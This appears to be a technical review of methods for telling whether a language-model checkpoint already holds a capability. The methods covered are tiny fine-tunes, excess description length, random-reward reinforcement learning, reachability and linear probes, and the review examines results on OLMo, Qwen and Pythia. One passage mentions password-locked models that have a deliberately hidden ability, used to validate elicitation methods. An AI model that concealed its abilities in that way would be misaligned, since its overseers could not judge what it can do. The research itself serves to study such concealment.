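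Besides rewarding answers at random, one way to keep fine-tuning from teaching the solution is to make it too small to carry the solution. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. For example, if a model scored 30% before fine-tuning and 70% after it, recovering half of the gap would bring it to 50%. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of parameters grew, and this held across task formats, model sizes and model families.

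At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, however many examples they are trained on. The correct letters for MMLU's 14,042 test questions would take about 28,000 bits. A body of knowledge can't fit into 200 bytes, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to close half the gap. But 10,000 parameters can hold 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, which is enough for the model to learn a fair amount. The 95% figure is therefore much weaker evidence of a latent capability than the 50% figure, which is the best case and not the typical one.

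Even a tiny update can turn a partial capability into a full one. In Yang and colleagues' linear network, raising a single weight from 0.25 to 1 would make the network fully competent, but it would be odd to say that the network already had a finished but hidden capability. The experiments with randomly chosen parameters also don't show when in pretraining a capability formed. Someone would have to repeat them on successive checkpoints to find out.

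### Counting the information in fine-tuning

The number of parameters limits how much fine-tuning could teach, but it does not show how much a model actually learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. Before the model trains on an example, its loss on the correct answer, measured in bits, shows how much the answer surprised it. Excess description length, or EDL, adds up this surprise over all n training examples and subtracts the total that the finished model would have on n new ones:

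EDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new questions.

Suppose that two models start by guessing on four-option questions, for a loss of 2 bits each, and that both average 0.5 bits after training on 1,000 examples. The first model's loss drops to 0.5 after ten examples, so its total loss over training is 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.5 = 515 bits and its EDL is 515 − 1,000 × 0.5 = 15 bits. The second model improves steadily, so its loss averages 1.25 bits over training, its total is 1,250 bits and its EDL is 750 bits. A before-and-after comparison would show the same improvement for both, but the second model absorbed 50 times as much information from the examples.

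Donoway and colleagues work through several idealised cases. When the labels are random, the EDL is zero on average, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new questions. When the model already holds several candidate rules, a single example may be enough to pick out the right one. The correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", for instance, and one example shows which kind is wanted. If the model has to learn many separate concepts, it must see examples of all of them, which takes about 225 examples on average for 50 concepts drawn at random. Learning the answer format causes a burst of information early in training that is easy to mistake for the capability itself, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

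*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to real language models on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, often only a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge of the task.

The measure has two weaknesses as a test of a pretraining checkpoint. Donoway and colleagues point out that the EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model, so a different learning rate can change the result. A low EDL may also mean that the task is simple. If the right option is nearly always the longest one, a model can learn to choose the longest option from very few examples without knowing any of the answers. Researchers can test such methods on models with a deliberately planted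 hidden ability, such as the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), because they already know the ability is there.

### Transfer to unlike problems

Researchers can also test whether the gain extends to problems whose solutions aren't in the fine-tuning examples. For example, they could fine-tune a checkpoint on MMLU questions about law and history, then test it on chemistry. The training questions would teach the model to answer with a letter but very little chemistry. If its chemistry score rose well above guessing, most of the chemistry knowledge would have to come from pretraining. Snell and colleagues trained and tested on the same subjects, so their results don't show how much of the gain would carry over to new subjects.

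Transfer is harder to test in mathematics. Word problems about shopping and trains may look different but need the same steps, so a model could learn those steps from one kind and apply them to the other. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the second capability or the fine-tuning may have narrowed the model to the kind of problem it was trained on.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a practical case where transfer seems to have worked. The ZGCM Team at Zhongguancun Academy trained ZGCM-1, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, from scratch and included documents of up to 256,000 tokens in its mid-training. The team reports that fine-tuning on examples of moderate length was then enough for the model to reason over 256,000-token contexts. Since the examples were too short to teach this directly, the ability probably came from mid-training.

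### The same lesson for successive checkpoints

The usual control is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that cannot have the capability yet. An untrained network is the easiest choice, but it is a weak control because it can't read English and so will learn next to nothing from a few hundred exam questions. Outperforming it shows only that pretraining helped in some way.

An earlier checkpoint from the same run is a better comparison. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on their smaller training sets, the earliest checkpoints stayed near chance while later ones improved. So the examples alone were not enough, and the later checkpoints improved because of something the model had learned in between. That could have been the capability itself, or just background that made the capability quick to learn. A student who knows algebra can follow a short calculus course that would baffle a younger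 student, without having known calculus beforehand.

The ZGCM Team used this kind of comparison as a routine check. They took checkpoints from pretraining and from five points in mid-training, fine-tuned each one briefly on the same examples, and tested the results. Scores rose sharply between the end of pretraining and the end of mid-training:

| Benchmark | End of pretraining | End of mid-training |
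|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.8% | 74.1% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.3% | 73.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.6% | 72.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.2% | 72.6% |

If the model already had its final abilities at the end of pretraining, the short fine-tuning should have revealed them then too, unless it was a poor way to elicit them. New learning more likely explains most of the jump, because mid-training gave the model far more practice than light fine-tuning does. It covered about 600 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of them mathematics and another fifth code. The data also included some 35 million reasoning examples and a large collection of instructions with responses, which are close to what IFEval tests.

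The rise in MMLU scores may be misleading even as a measure of learning. When the team tested base checkpoints directly near the end of pretraining, without fine-tuning, the average MMLU score was 59.5%. After the short fine-tuning, it was 44.2%. The direct test used a subset of 1,425 questions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But if the difference is real, the fine-tuning hid some of the model's knowledge, and part of the later rise to 72.6% was only a recovery. Measured from 59.5%, the gain would be about 13 percentage points instead of 28.

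The last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning examples three times and the others twice, so the team treats the curves as diagnostic evidence and not as a matched test of what mid-training caused.

A more informative control would continue pretraining on the general mixture for another 600 billion tokens and then apply the same fine-tuning. The team's direct tests suggest that this would not raise the mathematics scores much, since the average GSM8K score rose only from 57.1% to 59.1% over roughly the last 1.7 trillion tokens of pretraining. Another useful test would fine-tune the checkpoint from the end of pretraining on larger and larger sets of examples. If a few thousand more examples raised the MATH-500 score from 36% to around 74%, the model probably had most of the ability by the end of pretraining, whereas if the same gain took billions of tokens of worked mathematics, the model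 learned the ability during mid-training.

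## Can training that never reveals correct answers still raise a model's score?

Fine-tuning and rewards for correct answers may both teach a model the task they are meant to test. Random rewards avoid this because they contain no information about which answer is right. Training on them can still raise a model's score a great deal, and Mao and colleagues have proposed using such training to test what a checkpoint can already do.

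### Rewards from a coin flip

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples answers and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key or by running the code. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 therefore become 1, −1, 1 and −1. The update then makes every token of the first and third answers more probable and every token of the other two less probable. If all four rewards are equal, the results are zero and the rewards have no effect on the update.

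Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training with rewards decided by a fair coin raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, even though a wrong answer was as likely to be rewarded as a correct one. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from the Llama 3 and OLMo-2 families.

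### Rival explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a rule in GRPO called clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a fixed multiple of its old value. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often write their solutions as Python-like code without running it, and these solutions are correct more often than others. Training with random rewards raised their share from 65% to over 90%.

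Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how large the clipping effect can be and concluded that it gives the model no useful learning signal. They attribute the gains to the model's starting accuracy. Random rewards do harm when they reward a wrong answer or penalise a correct one, and a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers to reward. They also report gains in the QwQ and Llama families, though other groups did not find gains in Llama.

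The model may also have seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards* measured the model's gain on problems that had been public for years. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newly written benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

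Part of the gain may come from underestimating the model's score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the developers or standardised tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested correctly. Better prompts and answer parsing would have raised the score at least as much as training did in those cases. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

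### Reachability

Mao and colleagues approach the puzzle from the other direction. They ask what a response to random rewards reveals about the checkpoint that produced it. Their formal definition of reachability is

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup_A E_U[J(A_B(θ₀; U))].

Here θ₀ is the checkpoint, J is its score on the task, and A is a training procedure from a list fixed in advance. B is the training budget, and U is all the random choices made during training. E averages over those choices, and sup takes the highest average that any procedure on the list can achieve. A procedure that ends at 80% half the time and at zero otherwise therefore counts as 40%.

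Mao and colleagues use this to test what the model can already do by restricting the list to procedures that never use correct answers. Random-reward training is one of these, so its average gain is a lower bound on the gain achievable with the whole list.

They prove that the rewards in such training carry no information about correctness. Suppose two people train the same checkpoint using the same random numbers, but one has the right answer key and the other has a wrong one. At the first step, both draw the same question, sample the same answers and get the same coin flips, so they make the same update. Their models are therefore identical at the second step and, by the same argument, at every later step, so the answer key cannot have influenced the training.

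Updates from random rewards can still change a model's behaviour on average, even though their average push on the parameters is zero. For any given set of answers, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 are equally likely and push the parameters in opposite directions. If a model writes out its working 1% of the time, and a random update either multiplies or divides the odds of this by 2.7, the probability becomes 2.7% or 0.4%, which averages about 1.5%. The same update would lower a 90% probability to about 86% on average. Random training can therefore make rare behaviour more common, whether or not that behaviour is useful. The size and direction of the pushes also depend on which answers the model samples, and therefore on the checkpoint and the prompt.

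Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove the complete capability existed before training, because the model can still learn from the prompts and its own answers. They also acknowledge that it doesn't cover earlier decisions, including their choice of learning rate and another setting after 1,224 exploratory runs, which they judged against correct answers.

### Three stages in OLMo-2-7B

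Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing, so that the model could not simply recall the answers. They tested 25 checkpoints from pretraining and 12 from mid-training. Each run had 500 steps, with one question and four sampled answers per step, and trained only a small LoRA update. They did four runs per checkpoint with correct rewards and eight with random ones. They named three stages, which these checkpoints illustrate:

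| Stage | Checkpoint | Score before training | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens (end of pretraining) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

They interpret the receptive stage as one where the model has relevant knowledge and skills but cannot readily use them. They argue that by the autodidactic stage, training can help the model use that knowledge even without telling it which answers are correct. The name "dormant" fits the earliest stage less well, since nothing in the results indicates that the model already had the capability then.

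Similarly, in supervised fine-tuning, full worked solutions started to help at earlier checkpoints than solutions with the numbers masked. Mao and colleagues treat this comparison as qualitative because they had no scores for the individual runs.

### The same answers, given to two checkpoints

If Chen and colleagues are right, a later checkpoint might gain more because it samples better answers. Mao and colleagues tested this with the last pretraining checkpoint and a checkpoint 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They had each checkpoint answer 500 questions, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set of answers. The two checkpoints therefore trained on the same answers and rewards, including wrong answers rewarded by chance. The researchers repeated the experiment 16 times.

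| Source of the answers | Model trained on them | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from both sets, so the quality of the sampled answers cannot be the whole explanation. But the evidence that it improves more is weaker than the evidence that it changes more. On the answers from the pretraining checkpoint, it did better than the other model in only 6 of the 16 pairs and worse in 9. Only one of six planned tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and that test compared the size of the changes regardless of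 direction.

This experiment did not use clipping, yet six of the 16 runs in the last row gained more than ten points. In an earlier set of runs, clipping was switched on but never took effect, and five of 15 runs with random rewards and four answers per question gained more than ten points. Clipping therefore isn't necessary for large gains in OLMo-2, although it may contribute to those in Qwen2.5-Math.

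### Training on gibberish

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. They used the checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and still tested it on real arithmetic. In one version, the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, but had gibberish in place of the question. In the other, the whole prompt was gibberish. They ran each version 32 times.

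With the instruction, one run rose to 68.5% and three others gained more than ten points. Without it, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout. The training included no arithmetic questions, so the gains cannot come from practice on them, and the model must have acquired most of the arithmetic earlier. One run trained on unrelated exam questions with the same instruction reached 86.5%.

However, the average final score with the instruction was 17.5%, lower than before training, and eight of the 32 runs fell to 5% or less. Half of the runs with the instruction moved up or down by more than ten points, while none of the runs without it did, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Four runs with the instruction made large gains, compared with none without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The two versions also drew their random tokens from slightly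 different lists, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

Some runs of other models also improved with the instruction. Four of eight Qwen2.5-7B runs gained more than ten points, and one of those four reached 91.5%. Only one of eight Llama-3.1-8B runs gained that much, and the model's average score fell.

### Averages and best runs

The 26.8-point average gain in the autodidactic stage comes from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The average over all 12 was about 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3-point gain at the end of pretraining, which counts as a weak response. Reachability is defined using averages, so by that definition mid-training as a whole is hardly a separate stage.

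The range of outcomes changed clearly in mid-training. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or more, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training did. Another 20 reached 50% at some point and then fell back below it. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers for the first 50 steps and then assigned rewards by coin flip. Two of the five runs reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100, but ended at 1.0% and 3.0%. Random rewards can erase a capability as well as bring it out, so a failed run is weak evidence that the model lacked one.

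Several of the most striking results are best runs. With correct rewards, two checkpoints with equal starting scores reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, but averaged 5.3% and 31.1%. The later checkpoint is ahead on both measures, though four runs each are too few for a significance test to confirm it. The full scan of checkpoints, which shows the three stages most clearly, also plots best runs, and it takes the best of eight for random rewards but only the best of four for correct ones.

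Picking the best run works like pass@k, with whole training runs in place of sampled answers. If each run has a one in six chance of ending above 50%, the best of eight will do so about 77% of the time. Picking the best run requires the answer key, so the procedure as a whole uses correct answers. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of eight runs adds at most three bits of information.

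Three bits of information are too few to teach a model arithmetic, but they are enough to pick out the run in which the model happened to settle on a useful habit. Choosing among the 34 combinations of settings in the exploratory runs would add about five more bits. A large gain in even one run is therefore good evidence that most of the capability was already in the checkpoint, though it doesn't show that random-reward training reliably brings it out.

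### Code, lookup and other models

The difference between averages and best runs is larger on the other two tasks. One was writing short Python programs. The other, lookup, was the set of questions about invented facts. In both, Mao and colleagues report that large gains from random rewards appeared mainly in mid-training, based on the best runs. The averages below follow from their scores for the individual runs:

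| Task | Mid-training checkpoint | Score before training | Best run, random rewards | Average, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | +5 billion tokens | 7.0% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Python programs | +13 billion | 0% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| Python programs | +26 billion | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Python programs | +50 billion | 0% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
| Lookup | +5 billion | 55.0% | 81.0% | 18.2% |
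| Lookup | +13 billion | 66.0% | 79.5% | 39.8% |
| Lookup | +26 billion | 49.5% | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| Lookup | +50 billion | 46.5% | 81.0% | 39.4% |

On lookup, random rewards lowered the average score at all four checkpoints. On programming, random rewards first produced a large gain in mid-training, which was also when correct rewards first worked consistently, so there was no clear receptive stage.

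The pattern in OLMo-3-7B was closer to the one in arithmetic. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised its arithmetic score from 15.5% to over 90%, while random rewards lowered it on average. Near the end of mid-training, random rewards raised the average from 30.0% to 47.7%, and four of the eight runs gained more than ten points. Correct rewards improved SmolLM2-1.7B only at the last of four checkpoints, where two runs reached 54% and 78%, and random rewards had little effect at any checkpoint.

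### Better arithmetic or better habits?

Chandak and colleagues' objection that training may mainly teach a model to work with the test format also applies here. Mao and colleagues used a lenient scorer, which looks for the answer in several places and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the response. When a base model continues by inventing another question, the scorer can take a number from that question instead.

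When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the model invented its next question, the last pretraining checkpoint's score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. The mid-training checkpoint's score rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%, so the last checkpoint now scored higher of the two. If the trained runs would have scored the same under both rules, the gain of 79.5 points from correct rewards would shrink to about 40. In that case, much of the apparent hidden capability came from answers that the model had already written and the scorer had missed.

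Random rewards still raised the mid-training checkpoint's score under the stricter scoring rule. In the shared-answer experiment, its average rose from 14.5% to between 38% and 39%, depending on which set of answers it trained on, and half of the 32 runs gained more than ten points. But this only brought it to about where the pretraining checkpoint was before any extra training. The same training lowered the pretraining checkpoint's average to 28.8% or 21.2%. Mao and colleagues caution that nobody has validated this scoring rule.

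Of the 15 random-reward runs that ended at 50% or more, 11 also failed to learn the requested format, scoring zero when the scorer required the answer on a separate marked line, as the prompt asked. A possible explanation is that the mid-training checkpoint tended to go straight to the marked answer line, and the successful runs wrote out the steps instead. Writing out the steps can raise a score several times over, so this could produce a large gain without any new arithmetic ability. Mao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they say the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers it could already work out.

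### Does the order of the stages fit hidden competence?

If a capability forms before it becomes accessible, different elicitation methods should start to work at about the same checkpoint, before naive prompting does. But on arithmetic, correct rewards began to produce large gains at 839 billion tokens, about three trillion tokens before random rewards did. Correct rewards do supply some information, but a run has only 500 steps with four rewards each, so they can convey at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. A checkpoint that gains 80 points from this probably had much of the ability already.

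Random rewards started to work much later, at about the point where the score with ordinary prompting also rose, from 2.5% at the end of pretraining to 13.5% early in mid-training. So random rewards, which reveal nothing about correct answers, did not clearly bring out the ability before ordinary prompting did. Mid-training also included material similar to the test problems, so the model may have learned some of the arithmetic then. The best candidate for a hidden capability is programming at 13 and 50 billion tokens into mid-training, where the model scored zero with ordinary prompting and single runs with random rewards reached 14.5% and 19.0%. But the model had scored 7.0% with ordinary prompting at 5 billion tokens, so it may have shown the ability first and stopped showing it later.

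Mao and colleagues connect the three stages to the inequality that correct rewards help at least as much as random ones. This rules out a stage in which only random rewards work, but it does not determine the order of the remaining stages. Although the inequality is plausible, their proof does not establish it because the proof covers only procedures that never use correct answers.

The 41.5% score at the end of pretraining suggests that random rewards can fail to reveal a capability, since they barely raised the ordinary score there. Random rewards may therefore start to work when a model's habits become easy to change, rather than when it learns arithmetic. Applying the same scoring rule to all 37 checkpoints before any extra training would better show when the model learns arithmetic, and would take very little compute.

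## Do a model's internal states hold answers that its output does not give?

Every method described so far evaluates a model by the text it produces or the probabilities it gives to tokens. Probes are classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, so they can detect an answer that those states contain but the output does not give.

### Fitting a linear probe

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used probes to study when Pythia models learn to make a verb agree with its subject. One prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", not "is". They built 320 such prompts by combining 20 nouns, each in the singular and plural, with eight phrases like "to the cabinet".

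To fit a probe, they ran the model on each prompt, recorded the last hidden state before the readout and labelled it singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B this state, h, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is the list of weights, and w·h is the weighted sum. Fitting means adjusting w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe is called linear because it can only multiply the numbers by weights and add them.

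With 4,096 weights and 320 prompts, a probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly even if they are meaningless, so only its score on unseen prompts is informative. He and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and tested the probe on each group after fitting it on the other four. They put all prompts with the same noun in the same group, so the probe could not learn that "keys" is plural and then recognise the word in the test.

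### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe's good score on unseen prompts may still reflect what the probe learned more than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. They measured how much a probe can learn on its own by training it on a control task with random labels.

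Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can only succeed at the control task by identifying the word and memorising its label. They call the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task its selectivity.

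A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have got much of its score by memorising words, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

The control can also change a comparison between two sets of hidden states. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher. The same could happen with two checkpoints if word identity is easier to read from one of them.

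*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. A low control score may therefore show only that a probe memorises badly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels, given the hidden states. This measure penalises probes that need many examples or a complicated rule, much as excess description length does for fine-tuning.

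Shuffling labels at random can also produce a control that is too easy to beat. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into runs where it answered directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. They therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still beat these controls.

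### Four controls, and one that fails

He and colleagues compared their probes with four controls, each of which tests a different way of getting a good score without learning anything about the trained model:

| Control | What a high score would mean | Score in Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The procedure gives good scores whatever the labels are | Below 56% on agreement and number comparison |
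| Random numbers in place of hidden states | The probe can succeed without the model | Near 50% on simple agreement |
| Words of the prompt alone | The wording gives the answer away | Near 50% on simple agreement |
| Hidden states of the untrained model | The probe can read the answer before any training | 60% on simple agreement, 86% on number comparison |

The most revealing control is to probe the untrained model. On prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84? Answer:", a probe of the fully trained Pythia-6.9B was right practically every time, while the model itself preferred the correct number in only 63% of cases. But a probe of the untrained model scored 86%, so the gap between the trained model's probe and its output is not good evidence of a large hidden capability.

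An untrained network cannot compare numbers, but its hidden states still differ according to which numbers are in the prompt. He and colleagues kept each pair of numbers within one group, but the same number could appear in other pairs, so the probe could learn from its training prompts that a number such as 84 is usually the larger one. They conclude that the probe's result does not show the model encodes the comparison.

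### Present is not the same as usable

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information about the answer is present, and its presence is sometimes trivial. The prompt about 64 and 84, for example, already contains everything needed to answer it. Computing on the prompt can't add information about the answer beyond what the prompt and the model's parameters hold, but it can make that information easier to extract, just as decrypting a letter lets someone without the key read it.

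Usable information is the amount that a particular kind of reader, such as a probe, can extract. If half of the subjects are singular and half plural, knowing which a subject is provides one bit of information. A probe that is right half the time extracts none of it, and one that is right 93% of the time, with errors spread evenly, extracts about 0.63 bits. Training can increase usable information by rearranging the hidden states so that a weighted sum of their values is enough to separate singular from plural.

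The model's readout works like the probe. It has one row of weights for each token, and it scores "are" above "is" when the hidden state has a larger dot product with the row for "are". The difference between the two rows corresponds to the probe's w. The probe's weights are learned from labelled examples, whereas the readout's are learned from predicting text. If the probe is more accurate than the readout, the information lies in a direction that the readout does not use.

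Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) test this in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* by comparing the information about the right answer in the hidden state with the information in the model's choice. If a probe's guesses carry more information about the right answer than the model's choices do, the model must be failing to use information available to it.

In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong value after stretches of 256 filler tokens, a probe of its last layer identified the right value 74% of the time. Guessing from the full list of values would be right about 2% of the time, but 50% is a fairer comparison, because only two values appear in the prompt and a probe that identified both and picked one would be right about half the time. With 1,024 filler tokens, the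 model got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the researchers repeated the correct value near the question.

### Answers that finished models rarely or never give

Factual questions are closer to the idea of a hidden capability than Karim's task, because the answer has to come from the model's parameters instead of the prompt. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

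On trivia questions, the best probes reached 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best scores based on the models' output probabilities were 0.75 and 0.79. The probes worked best at the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

Recognising a likely mistake takes less knowledge than finding the right answer. A probe could predict an error by detecting that a question concerns an obscure person. The probes also failed to transfer between tasks that need different skills, which is evidence against a single internal signal of truth. However, Orgad and colleagues report that a model's hidden states can identify the correct answer even when the model keeps generating a wrong one.

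In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by ranking many answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the fraction of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. In one example, the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" has two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Its output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, while a probe ranked all eight correctly.

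They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and trained the probes on other questions. The probes did better than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, the probes' knowledge scores were 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

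For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model never got right. A random ranking would match that rate only if each question had about five distinct wrong answers, and 1,000 attempts at a hard question probably produce more.

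The probes might have learned to favour answers to which the model assigns high probability, because their correct training examples came from greedy decoding and their incorrect ones from more random sampling. But that bias would have lowered the ranking of answers the model never sampled, so it can't explain the most striking cases.

Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right on average, and using the probe to choose among the samples raised this only to 23.7%. The gain was small partly because the samples did not always include the right answer. When the candidates always included it, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

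These studies cannot confirm that the facts were in the models' training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could check this because the training text of the OLMo 2 models is public. For facts about things that appear only once in the pretraining text, probes scored 84% and the models' answers 54%. The 30-point gap is only a rough guide because the two scores come from different measures, and it narrowed in larger models. Probes of the 7B model also scored 61% and 64% on two sets of questions about events after its training data ends. Part of a probe's score on facts the model did see may likewise come from cues other than stored knowledge, so that score is best compared with these figures.

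### Why these gaps do not date anything

Gekhman's results are good evidence that some finished models hold facts that do not appear in their sampled answers. But such a gap in a finished model doesn't show which ability came first.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that asking a model whether an answer was true always ranked answers better than using the probability that the model would generate them. As with the facts in Elhelo's study, recognising an answer may be easier than producing it, and a probe may be the least demanding test.

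In *Exploring the LLM Journey from Cognition to Expression with Linear Representations*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) used four sets of multiple-choice questions to score the hidden states and outputs of Baichuan-7B and Baichuan-33B, two Chinese-English models, at several checkpoints. To score the hidden states, they gave the model each question with one option at a time and found the direction along which the states varied most. They then chose the option whose state lay furthest towards one end of that direction. To score the output, they listed all four options and checked the token the model produced.

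The hidden-state score began near 25%, which is chance, and stopped improving after about 2.4 trillion tokens for the 33B model and 1.5 trillion for the 7B model. The 33B model's output score was still well below its hidden-state score after 3 trillion tokens. Four rounds of supervised fine-tuning, each on a million tokens, nearly closed the gap, while the hidden-state score hardly changed. The pretraining data was about 750,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuning probably taught the model very few new facts.

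The order is real within one training run, but part of it may come from the tests. The two scores used different formats, and a base model has to learn to pick from a list of options, as the OLMo checkpoints did. Yan and colleagues also chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test questions, which inflates the hidden-state score in the same way as reporting the best of many prompts. When they scored the output by the probability of each option, its curve during pretraining had a similar shape to the hidden-state curve. The clear separation therefore comes at the end of training and is little evidence of which ability appeared first.

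### What changes when a word's score changes

He and colleagues looked much earlier in training and asked which part of the model was responsible for the delay. The score of a token v is h·w, where h is the last hidden state and w is the token's row in the readout. Both change during training. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δscore = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

where Δ means the change in a quantity. The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. If h and w were single numbers, and h grew from 2 to 3 while w grew from 1 to 2, the score would rise from 2 to 6. Of that rise of 4, the hidden state would account for 1, the readout for 2 and their joint change for 1. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell these contributions apart.

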